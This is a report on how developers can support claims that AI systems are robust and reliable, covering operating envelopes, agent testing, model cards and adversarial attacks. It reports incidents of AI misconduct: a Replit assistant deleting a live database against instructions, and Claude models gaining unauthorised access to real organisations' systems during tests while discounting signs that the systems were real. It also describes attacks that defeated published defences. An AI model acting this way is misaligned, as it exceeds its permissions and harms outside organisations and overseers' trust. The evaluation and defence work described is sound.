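# How developers can support claims that an AI model is robust and reliable

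## What a claim of robustness or reliability says

When developers call an artificial intelligence (AI) product robust or reliable, customers and regulators have to judge that claim. The claim is about how the product will behave later and elsewhere, such as with other users, on the thousandth request, after a connected database has failed, or under attack. A test score only measures how the product answered one set of questions on one occasion. Developers therefore need more evidence than a score, and how much more depends on exactly what they claim.

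### Accuracy, robustness and reliability

Accuracy is the share of test cases a system gets right, usually on one fixed test set. A spam filter that sorts 970 of 1,000 test messages correctly has an accuracy of 97%. Robustness is how well performance holds up when the inputs or conditions change in stated ways, such as when spammers start misspelling words. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a stated period under stated conditions.

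*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines reliability as the "ability of an ...", over a given interval and under given conditions. It takes this definition from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2022. Anyone who claims that a model is reliable has to specify the requirement, the interval and the conditions.

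NIST also took its definition of robustness from the ISO/IEC vocabulary, in which a robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The agency added that these circumstances should include uses nobody anticipated at the start. That is a sensible design aim, but nobody can test a system under circumstances they haven't thought of, so a developer who wants others to check a claim of robustness has to list the circumstances it covers.

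Researchers differ on how robustness, reliability and safety relate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness as one part of reliability, alongside consistency (whether repeated runs of the same task give the same result), predictability (whether a user can tell from the system's stated confidence when it is likely to fail) and safety (how much harm its failures do). The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) separates safety from robustness because a system can keep working under bad conditions and still cause harm. A developer can always describe what it measured, which matters more than the label it uses.

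An invented example shows how much an assistant's performance can differ across the three properties. A phone company tests two customer-service assistants, A and B, on the same 100 requests. It then repeats every request once a day for a working week, and finally rewords them all, so that "cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan".

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 100 requests | 90% | 90% |
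| Requests completed on all five days | 90 | about 59 |
| Accuracy after rewording | 89% | 72% |

Assistant A fails on the same ten requests every day, all of them refunds to foreign bank accounts. Assistant B has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any request on any day. If the days are independent, its chance of completing a given request five days in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The company can send foreign refunds to its staff, which leaves A with no failures on the original test. It can't do the same for B, because nobody can tell which request B will get wrong next. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also distinguishes failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, which an operator can work around, from failures that move from task to task, which an operator can't.

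If a developer reports only "90%", the phone company has no way to choose between A and B. Waiting for a more accurate model may not help much either, since Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has lagged behind accuracy in recent models. When NIST introduced a report on the statistics of AI testing in February 2026, it warned that common ways of reporting test results can mix up different notions of performance and misstate the uncertainty.

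Accuracy can also mislead because the world changes. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. New users, sensors or policies can cause it, as can a changed collection of documents. If the phone company launches a tariff that none of the 100 test requests mentioned, the inputs change, which statisticians call covariate shift. If the company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, customers send the same requests, but the right answer to some of them changes. This is concept drift, and an assistant that follows the old rule will start to fail on cases it used to pass. NIST advises developers to pair every accuracy figure with a test set that represents the expected conditions of use. This reduces the difference between test data and real data at launch, but can't prevent the data from shifting later.

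### What makes a claim testable

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability means little unless it comes with a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence, which they call the "reliability triangle". A failure definition is a written rule for which outcomes and actions count as failures and how severe each one is. The operating envelope is the set of documented conditions under which the claim holds. The evidence combines tests before release with monitoring and the study of incidents afterwards, and it supports the claim only while the conditions stay materially the same.

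What a reliability claim means depends on how failure is defined, and people can disagree about the definition. Pan and colleagues want it to cover how a system reaches a result as well as the result itself. On that view, an assistant that pays the correct refund after opening another customer's file has failed. If a system produces a chain of reasoning, they also count a correct answer that follows from an invalid chain as a reasoning failure. A developer whose tests check only final answers would report a lower failure rate for the same product. Pan and colleagues also count it as a success when a system recognises that it cannot support a conclusion and passes the case to a person. This seems right for a medical or legal question, but an assistant that handed every request to a person would then never fail. A definition that counts hand-overs as successes therefore also needs to limit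 their number.

Driverless cars show why the definition of failure matters. Pan and colleagues studied cars that four companies tested on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019, and defined a failure as a disengagement, meaning that the car leaves autonomous mode. A disengagement is not a crash, so the count leaves out dangerous driving when nobody takes over and includes cases where a cautious driver takes over early. The definition is usable because it is explicit and the companies had to report disengagements, but a low count does not establish a low rate of collisions.

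By this standard, the claim "our assistant is robust" can't be checked, because it doesn't specify what the assistant has to withstand or what would count as failure. Pan and colleagues fill in a short form for the California cars that covers the intended function, the envelope, the failure definition, the measures, the data, the monitoring and the limits. Filling in the same headings for the assistant turns the vague sentence into a claim that can be checked. The product and figures here are invented.

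| Element | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Intended function | The assistant answers billing questions and carries out refunds, cancellations and address changes for a phone company. |
| Conditions | Logged-in customers write in English. The claim does not cover deliberate attacks. |
| Severe failure | The assistant moves the wrong sum of money, changes an account without the customer's consent, or shows one customer's data to another. |
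| Minor failure | The assistant gives a wrong answer or leaves a request unfinished. A hand-over to staff is not a failure, but the assistant may hand over at most 10% of requests. |
| Robustness | When customers reword their requests, the share that the assistant handles without failure falls by no more than 2 percentage points. |
| Reliability | In each calendar month, at most 1 request in 1,000 ends in a severe failure and at most 3 in 100 in a minor one. |
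| Evidence | Before release, testers ran 5,000 past requests in the original wording and in four rewordings. Each month, auditors check 5,000 live conversations drawn at random. |
| Limits | The claim lapses when the developer changes the model, the instructions or the billing software, until new tests are complete. |

The phone company can now test the claim, for instance by rewording a few thousand requests. A drop of 6 points would show that the claim is false. The company can see before signing that the claim does not apply to customers who write in Spanish or to fraudsters. It can also dispute the thresholds. If it gets 100,000 requests a month, one severe failure per 1,000 requests means 100 a month, which may be too many if each one exposes someone's private data.

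### Models, systems and agents

The last row of the table depends on the difference between a model and a system. A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A customer uses a deployed system, which consists of the model, its standing instructions (the prompt), the software tools it can call, a retrieval component that looks up documents and adds them to the input, stored memory, permissions, and often a person who checks the output.

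Failures can arise from how these parts interact. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant whose retrieval component finds an outdated repair procedure. The model presents it as current, the technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong. No part appears to have failed when examined alone, and even perfect test results for the model would not have revealed the problem.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks of safety-related behaviour: bias, truthfulness, needless refusals, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered both directly and from inside three kinds of surrounding software, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. Software that made the model alternate between reasoning and acting lowered the models' average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, as did software that used several cooperating copies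 of the model. The third kind, map-reduce, splits a question into pieces, sends them to separate copies of the model and merges the replies. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points.

The averages hid opposite effects on different models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer who had seen only one model's result would have predicted the wrong direction for the other.

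Some of this is a measurement effect. When the map-reduce software split up multiple-choice questions, it usually dropped the answer options, so the copies of the model received open questions. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open formats shifted most scores by about 5 to 20 points even without any such software, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. The surrounding software explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The experiment also measured safety scores, not failure rates over time. So it establishes that the behaviour of one configuration can't be inferred from tests of another, but not that surrounding software generally makes models worse. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

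Evidence about a model can still help a company pick a model to build on, and it can rule out a model that fails even under easy conditions. To apply that evidence to a system built on the model, a developer has to show that the added parts don't change the tested behaviour. Earlier evidence may also no longer hold when a system changes after release, so Pan and colleagues recommend that developers record every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest the parts it affects.

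The distinction matters most for AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent as an AI system that pursues a goal, often one that a user has set in ordinary language, using tools such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer. The tools and the code that connects them to the model are called scaffolding. Agents plan and act with much less human oversight than a chatbot needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) identifies the ability to act and directly affect other systems as the important difference from earlier generative AI.

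When an AI model can take actions, its failures can do direct damage. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database against its instructions. An accuracy score would count this as one failed task, the same as a misplaced comma. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. If a task takes 20 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the whole task, the agent completes only about 82% of its tasks. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the true figure may be higher, but a developer has to measure whole tasks to find out.

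### Who has to be convinced

Customers have to decide whether to buy a system and how far to rely on it. Bengio and colleagues name uncertainty about the reliability, security and trustworthiness of agents as a barrier to their adoption. How much reliability is enough depends on the use. A system that is right 90% of the time may be good enough if an employee reviews each output, but unacceptable if outputs take effect without review. In its comment to NIST, Princeton University therefore asks developers to say which of these arrangements a claim assumes. Customers also have their own reason to ask, because they may be held responsible for what the system does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, the tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares.

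A regulator decides whether to allow a product or a use of it, and whether to penalise a company for making a claim it could not support. Some regulators encounter AI through the companies they already supervise. A framework for bank examiners from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) focuses less on a system's technical sophistication than on what the bank permits it to do, what would happen if its output were unfit for purpose, and what evidence shows that the controls continue to work. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start payments may pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps to draft internal documents. A developer who sells to banks therefore has to persuade them with evidence that they can also show to an examiner.

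That evidence comes in several kinds:

- Documentation of the operating conditions tells a customer whether an intended use falls within the claim.
- Testers who attack a system look for the inputs on which it does worst.
- A certificate is a mathematical proof that no input within a stated range of changes can alter a model's output in a forbidden way.
- Statistical demonstration counts failures over many trials and works out how high the true failure rate could still be.
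- In a stress test, developers make deliberate changes, or perturbations, such as rewording a request or breaking a tool, and measure how far performance drops.
- Records from use set the number of failures against exposure, the amount of use in miles, tasks or tool calls.
- Tests by outsiders check a developer's claims with people who did not build the system.

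## Documenting the conditions under which a claim holds

Before relying on a claim of reliability, customers have to find out whether their use falls within the operating envelope, the conditions under which the claim holds. Engineers in driving and aviation call this an operational design domain. According to *Operational design domain (ODD)*, a glossary entry from the software company Voxel51, the concept comes from SAE J3016, a standard for driving automation. Nobody can show that a driverless car is safe everywhere, so developers specify the roads, areas, speeds, weather and times of day for which they designed it. A good record on motorways in clear weather is little evidence that the car is safe on city streets in snow.

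### Building an envelope

To build an envelope, a developer chooses the attributes that affect performance and sets a permitted range for each. The developer then tests the system inside those ranges and at their edges, gives it a way to detect that it has left the envelope, and decides what should happen when it does.

A weld-inspection project at the carmaker Renault has all five. People now inspect the welds on Renault's car bodies, and the company wants software to approve the sound ones from photographs. Confiance AI's *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, a 2025 competition from a French research programme, gave entrants 22,851 photographs, 500 of them showing defects, and asked them to build a component that labels each weld as sound, defective or unknown. If a photograph lies outside the envelope, the component must label the weld "unknown", and an operator inspects it. As long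 as the component detects such photographs, they take up some of the operator's time but don't lead it to approve a defective weld.

The organisers altered photographs by set amounts to test robustness. Confiance AI's *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* gives those amounts, and they don't match the documented envelope.

| Attribute | Documented range | Range in the robustness test |
|---|---|---|
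| Brightness | 60 to 140 | Darker and brighter until a person can't see the weld |
| Blur | "Variable", with no limit | Blurrier until a person can't see the weld |
| Rotation | −10° to +10° | −30° to +30° |
| Shift of the part | 5 mm, or about 100 pixels | 0 to 20 pixels along each axis |

The rotation test covers a range three times as wide as the envelope, so a component that followed the rules and answered "unknown" at 20 degrees would probably lose robustness points. The shift test stops at a fifth of the documented distance, so it supports a claim about roughly 1 mm and provides no evidence for the other 4 mm. Blur has no documented limit to test. The organisers give brightness in lumens, a unit for the light a lamp emits, so a buyer can't tell from the figure how to measure the brightness of a photograph.

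The wrong rotation range has also spread. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) gives the documented range as −30 to +30 degrees, while the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection*, a later description of the same project, still gives −10 to +10 degrees. An engineer who trusted the wider range could mount a camera at 25 degrees and believe the claim still held.

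The organisers scored the detection of exits separately, and they made this task easy. Confiance AI told an entrant that they had chosen test images people would find unambiguous, some clear and others with very poor visibility. A high score therefore shows that the component can detect an unusable picture, but not that it can detect a weld tilted by 12 degrees, which is outside the envelope and perfectly visible.

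Detecting when a model is operating outside its envelope, the conditions under which the claim holds, may be easier than responding. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, engineers at the train maker Alstom, point out that many methods can detect when incoming data differ from the training data. A developer that then has to retrain the model must also revise the envelope and validate both again, which is slow and expensive.

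### Combinations of conditions

The weld test varies one attribute at a time, but setting a separate range for each attribute also allows combinations of extreme values, which the test never covers. A photograph can be as dark as the rules allow, tilted by 10 degrees, shifted by 5 mm and somewhat blurred, and still meet every limit. Together, the four changes may hide a crack that would have been visible with any one of them alone.

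The number of combinations to test grows quickly as attributes are added. Four attributes at five levels each give 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or test cells. Changing one attribute at a time from a normal photograph covers 17 of them. If the developer also tests 12 types of weld, there are 7,500 cells, and testing 100 photographs in each would require 750,000 photographs. Ten attributes at five levels each give almost 10 million cells.

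Testers can save effort by testing only enough combinations for every pair of levels to occur together at least once. For the four weld attributes, 25 well-chosen cells are enough. A failure that needs three conditions at once can still go undetected, so this approach is reasonable only where such failures are rare or do little harm.

Some combinations of parameter values also don't belong in the envelope. A car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed, and a safe landing speed depends on wind and visibility. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore distinguish the list of parameters and their ranges, which they call the taxonomy, from the relations among them, which they call the ontology. Experts can often write down the ranges, but the relations are much harder to specify, especially when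 they involve something as complicated as weather.

### Deriving an envelope from data

Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, let recorded data supply the relations. Each record of acceptable operation is a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. Every recorded point lends some "affinity" to the conditions around it. For a single attribute, the affinity that record *i* gives to a condition *x* is

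αᵢ(x) = exp(−d² / 2w²),

where *d* is the distance between them and *w* is a width. At the record itself the affinity is 1, at a distance of one width it is about 0.61, and at three widths about 0.01. With several attributes, each has its own width. The method then combines all *N* records:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

A condition with an affinity of 0.6 to each of two records has a total affinity of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A condition lies inside the envelope if its total affinity reaches a threshold.

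The data also determine the kernel widths and the threshold. Records in crowded regions get wide kernels that bridge the gaps to their neighbours, and isolated records get narrow ones, so a single anomalous reading adds little to the range of accepted conditions. To set the threshold, the developer holds back some acceptable records and decides what share of such records it is willing to exclude wrongly, say 10%. If it also has records of forbidden conditions, it caps the affinity at those points. Where the affinity exceeds the cap, the method shrinks the kernel that contributes most, and repeats this until every forbidden point is below the cap.

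The team tested the method on artificial shapes, such as rings and bananas, and on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. For the vertical part, they marked a region as forbidden and compared the method with a convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the records. The hull wrongly included 54.7% of test points from the forbidden region. The kernel method included 4.2% when built from only the acceptable records, and 0.55% after the team added records from the forbidden region as constraints.

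Over 99% of the conditions the method admitted were valid according to the known envelope, but at the threshold for a 10% budget it admitted only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The budget limits wrong exclusions only among conditions like those in the records, and the records don't cover large parts of the valid space. The method treats conditions far from any record as outside the envelope, even if the system would handle them well, which is a sensible default for an aircraft.

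The opposite error, leaving unsafe conditions inside the envelope, is more dangerous. It happens when those conditions occur in the records and nobody has marked them as forbidden. Christensen and colleagues say that their envelope reflects where data are dense, not where operation is safe. They didn't test it under distribution shift or with mislabelled records. The width can also matter a great deal when data are thin. In an artificial case with five attributes and a fixed threshold, the derived region and the true one shared at most 3% of their combined volume under the default rule, and up to 59% with a narrower width.

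### How often each condition occurs

A boundary doesn't specify how a developer should distribute its tests within it, and that distribution can change the measured accuracy. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a system that tells dogs from cats and recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers who both stay within the boundary and calculate correctly get different results. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%, while the other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there would see an accuracy of 90.7%.

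Wiesbrock's remedy is to attach probabilities to the envelope. The developer divides the envelope into classes, such as "black dog", and estimates how often each occurs. If 3/7 of the animals are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, black dogs have a probability of 1/7 and should make up about one test in seven. The developer should keep dividing the classes until the system's failure rate is roughly the same throughout each one. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can do this systematically for a realistic system.

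Wiesbrock asks only for the frequency of each attribute on its own and rough rules for how attributes depend on each other, because listing a probability for every combination would take impossibly large tables. One such rule is that high-speed railway lines have gentler curves. An algorithm then looks for a joint distribution that keeps the stated frequencies exactly and follows the rules as closely as those frequencies permit. The developer can also add noise to a rule to allow for exceptions, such as straight regional lines.

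Developers can reuse existing tests by reweighting the results to match a customer's conditions. Cats are 10% of the pictures in the tests with 100 cats and 900 dogs, but 57% of the animals the customer will meet. If each cat result counts 5.7 times and each dog result about 0.48 times, the estimated accuracy for that customer is 90.7%. This estimate is less certain than is usual for a thousand tests, because the 100 cat results carry more than half of the weight.

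Reweighting can't help with a class that has no tests, and a condition that nobody put in the model has no probability. This method therefore relies on somebody having thought of unfamiliar conditions, whereas the kernel method excludes them. Wiesbrock's example applies the method to automatic trains, with weather, track, signals and road crossings, but many of the frequencies are assumptions and it doesn't include tests of a real train system.

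Representative tests can also hide a bad result for one group. In Wiesbrock's example, the law or a contract allows a train's detection system to miss one in 100 million people on the track. The system misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average just about meets the target, but dark-skinned people face double the permitted risk. The developer has to restrict the distribution to each group in turn and test the claim on it. The developer also has to test separately for rare and dangerous conditions such as fog, which a representative sample would barely include.

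### General-purpose models and agents

All of these methods need attributes that someone can list and measure, such as the tilt of a weld. A chatbot's users can write anything, and a category such as "questions about tax" has no precise boundary that a program could check.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues nevertheless argue that all AI applications would benefit from the kind of boundary that developers of driverless cars document. An earlier proposal shows how this could look for general-purpose models. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, replaces roads and weather with five categories:

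- the field of application, such as law or health
- the people involved, from users to those whose data trained the model
- the parts of the system where harm can arise
- protected characteristics such as age, disability and race
- the assets at stake, such as data and money

Khlaaf proposes that developers carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended application. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying "vehicles" in general. Unless an assessment is limited to one application, Khlaaf argues, a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to assess its risks.

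The argument for assessing one application at a time is convincing, and buyers can apply it now by asking for evidence about their own use. But the categories do less than an operating envelope does for a car. Although they help people search for hazards, a monitor can't use a category like "health" to determine whether the next message is within the intended conditions. Khlaaf also leaves the likelihood of each harm to later research.

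The conditions under which a claim holds are harder to document for agents, because agents partly create their own inputs. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices to find the assumptions behind them. Testers usually assume that they can list the inputs in advance, but an agent chooses which sources to consult while it works, and a retrieved document may contain text that the agent treats as an instruction. Testers also assume a fixed set of tools, but some agents can gain tools or helper agents after the tests. An agent with a memory may behave differently a month later without any update that would prompt a new test.

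Sorting actions into classes also fails. In one of their scenarios, a military agent proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance unit changing support areas. The other protects the main force, and moving it would leave that force exposed an hour before it goes into action. A tester who groups both moves under "reassign a unit" and samples only one could easily miss the dangerous one.

Richard and colleagues propose a bounded mission envelope. The developer claims only that people can trust an agent in one role, such as advising or planning, under stated assumptions. Testers then draw scenarios from that envelope and report how much of it they covered. For actions with serious consequences, a separate check compares each proposed action with written rules before the agent can carry it out.

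This check is probably also the most useful part for agents outside the military. A company can specify which accounts its assistant may open and the largest refund it may pay, even though it can't predict every message the assistant will read. These limits hold for unforeseen inputs as long as the check works and the agent can't bypass it. An agent can still make mistakes within the limits, such as refunding the wrong customer.

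Weather, road types and speeds are comparatively easy to state in advance, but on a battlefield an opponent looks for conditions that the mission envelope left out. Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented practices can't support broad claims about such systems today. They offer the mission envelope as a claim that evidence could support once the methods mature.

### When an envelope is too narrow

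A developer can make almost any claim true by narrowing the conditions it covers. Like an assistant that hands every request to staff, a weld inspector that always answers "unknown" is safe but useless. The competition's scoring therefore penalizes unnecessary referrals as well as missed defects. Passing a defective weld adds 3,000 penalty points, sending a sound one to the operator adds 20, and passing a sound one adds 0.4. With 22 defective welds in 1,000, and counting the smaller penalties for defective welds that the component catches or sends on, always answering "unknown" adds about 20,500 points per 1,000 welds, compared with about 970 for a faultless component. On the competition's overall scale, always answering "unknown" earns about 10 out of 100.

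Buyers rarely get such a calculation. They need to know both the failure rate inside the envelope and the share of their own work that falls inside it. If an assistant is 99.9% reliable on 30% of a phone company's requests, the company still needs staff for the other 70%. The assistant may still be worth buying because it reduces their work by 30%. A reliability claim that omits the share can mislead, as with an AI-text detector that worked only on academic text. The share depends on the buyer's traffic, so the seller often can't calculate it alone, but Wiesbrock's method would let the two calculate it together.

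Restricting a system to its tested conditions can also remove the capability the buyer wanted. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of military activity and passes it from one watch officer to the next. If its operators froze its memory, the test evidence would stay valid for longer, but the agent could no longer do the handover.

### Model cards and system cards

Customers of general-purpose models mostly find the documented conditions in a model card or system card. A model card is a short document that lists a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card is a longer report on a model and the safeguards around it, usually with safety test results. For high-risk systems, EU law also requires instructions for use.

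Model cards usually describe intended uses in words and report scores on named tests. They seldom give ranges of conditions, list untested combinations, or explain how a customer's system could detect that it has left the tested conditions. Khlaaf made a related complaint that most assessments of algorithms examine a system's general properties without considering where it will operate. Part of the gap is unavoidable because a model's developer doesn't know its customers' prompts and tools. Gringras's experiments with the software around a model suggest how much these can matter.

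A card can also describe test conditions that differ from those of the released product. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tests a new model's cybersecurity abilities, it switches off the safeguards that accompany the released product. This is the right way to find out what the underlying model can do, but a reader who wants to know how the product behaves needs to know that the safeguards were off.

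In 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had been wrong about the conditions of some of its tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, describes tests in which the model was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. The machines were online, but neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that had built the tests knew this, because they had misunderstood each other. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

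In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case of similar severity. The wrong description had gone unnoticed for months. A prompt included the line "No internet access", and apparently nobody had checked whether this was true of the machines. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the error sooner.

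Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but it withdrew that interpretation in September. The models had discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of one incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The false test condition had created the opportunity for harm, but it didn't fully explain the models' behavior.

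Earlier system cards had reported milder forms of both behaviours. However, the tests before release did not include an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic has since built one, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%. Because the new exercise is a simulation, Anthropic is cautious about what these rates mean for real systems.

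On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident with a different cause. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so a connection that nobody knew about can't explain the model's unauthorised actions on the live internet.

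## Worst-case evidence from attacks and mathematical guarantees

A system can work well on almost all inputs within its documented conditions and still fail on a few. Most users will never type those inputs, but an attacker looks for them. Someone who wants a refund they aren't owed needs only one wording that works, so the phone company learns little about fraud from a good average on typical requests.

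Researchers have studied this problem most closely in image classifiers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an altered image that is close to the original but that the classifier mislabels. Under the ℓ∞ measure, the distance between the two images is the largest change to any single value. Computers usually store brightness as a number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets an attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8, which most people would hardly notice. Under the ℓ2 measure, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

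Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every change within a chosen limit. Nobody can try every change, but attacks and proofs can put bounds on the figure. If attacks make the classifier fail on 40% of the images, its robust accuracy is at most 60%. If the developer can also prove that it gets 35% of the images right under every allowed change, its robust accuracy is between 35% and 60%. A range this wide can make it impossible to tell which of two classifiers is more robust.

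In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give an example with two networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. For each of 10,000 test photographs, a program had 1,000 seconds to prove that no change of up to 2/255 leads to a wrong answer, or to find a change that does.

| | Standard network | Wider network |
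|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered photographs | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| Proved robust | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Undecided when time ran out | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| Possible robust accuracy | 66.0% to 72.6% | 60.3% to 74.6% |

Against a perfect attacker, the wider network could be about 9 points more robust than the standard one or 12 points less, so nobody knows which would do better. The standard network is the better choice for a buyer who needs a guarantee.

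### How published defences fell

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Each paper claimed that its defence worked even against an attacker with full knowledge of the network and the defence. Attack programs usually follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image increases the classifier's error fastest. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless, which stopped the usual programs from finding adversarial examples but did not eliminate those examples.

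The researchers' adapted attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Five of the seven classifiers were right on 5% of images or fewer. The other two defences relied on adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the network to classify them correctly. The new attacks did not contradict the claims made by the inventors of the better of these two, but it kept only 47% accuracy under attack, while an ordinary network of a similar kind gets 95% of unaltered images right.

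Some of these failures were visible in advance. If testers allow unlimited changes to an image, an attack should always succeed, since it can turn the picture into something else. Allowing larger changes should never make attacks less successful. When a developer's results break either rule, the test attack was faulty and the reported robustness is probably too high. A buyer can check this without knowing how the defence works, provided the developer reports results for several limits on the size of the changes.

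Almost no papers in 2017 tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all 13 of the recent defences they selected from leading conferences. Most of these defences had added no robustness. The researchers needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those the defences' inventors had tried. The inventors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

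Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they studied, but they chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how often defences fail. They did settle on the list before they knew the results, and the inventors of 12 of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked. By then, a developer's claim that a defence had passed adaptive tests could be true and still be poor evidence that the defence was robust.

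One response was to standardise the test. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if it survives all four. Developers can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings, and their scores are comparable. *RobustBench* (2020) used AutoAttack to build a public ranking of classifiers. But Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. RobustBench therefore invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest that a score is too high. A poor AutoAttack score is good grounds for rejecting a defence, but a defence that scores well still needs testing against attacks designed for it.

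The standard test may also be too harsh in one respect. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that simple detectors catch nearly all images that AutoAttack alters at the default limit of 8/255, so the score might underestimate the safety of a product with such a detector. This depends on the attacker not knowing about the detector. Tramèr and colleagues got past several detection-based defences, so a detector needs its own adaptive tests.

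### What a failed attack shows

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to find only one way through, whereas a defender has to show that there is none. A failed attack shows that one group of people, with certain tools and a certain amount of time, did not find a way through. This is still useful to a buyer whose likely attackers are less capable than the testers. To make that comparison, the buyer needs to know:

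- what the attackers could see, such as the model's weights, its standing instructions or the rules of its filters
- how many people worked for how long, and how many attempts or how much computing they used
- whether they changed their methods after studying the defence
- what they were allowed to change and what counted as success

The phone company learns none of this from the claim "Our assistant withstood expert attack." It would learn more if the developer reported that five specialists spent 300 hours attacking the assistant with access to its instructions, and that one of them obtained another customer's address after 210 hours. The company could then estimate what an attack would cost and compare that with what a stolen address is worth, even though the second report sounds worse.

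A failed attack is more informative when the testers had more access to the system, because an attacker who knows everything about a system can do anything that a less informed attacker can. If testers used only the public website, their result no longer applies once the system's instructions leak. Even the result of a thorough test becomes weaker evidence over time, because attackers learn from each other while the tested version stays the same.

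Language models are in much the same position in 2026 as image classifiers were in 2020. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and surround them with filters, which can make attacks take more time and resources, but skilled and persistent testers still get past these defenses. Testing is also harder than it was for image classifiers. Someone attacking a chatbot has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit and can write anything, or plant text in a document that an agent will read. Often someone also has to judge whether a reply was harmful enough to count as a success. The strength of a claim that a language model resists attack therefore depends heavily on who attacked it and how hard they tried.

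### Randomized smoothing

The repeated failures led some researchers to look for defences that come with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe how to build such a defence from any classifier. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve), and its standard deviation σ sets its strength. An attacker's small change has little effect because the noise is so much larger.

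The resulting "smoothed" classifier gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

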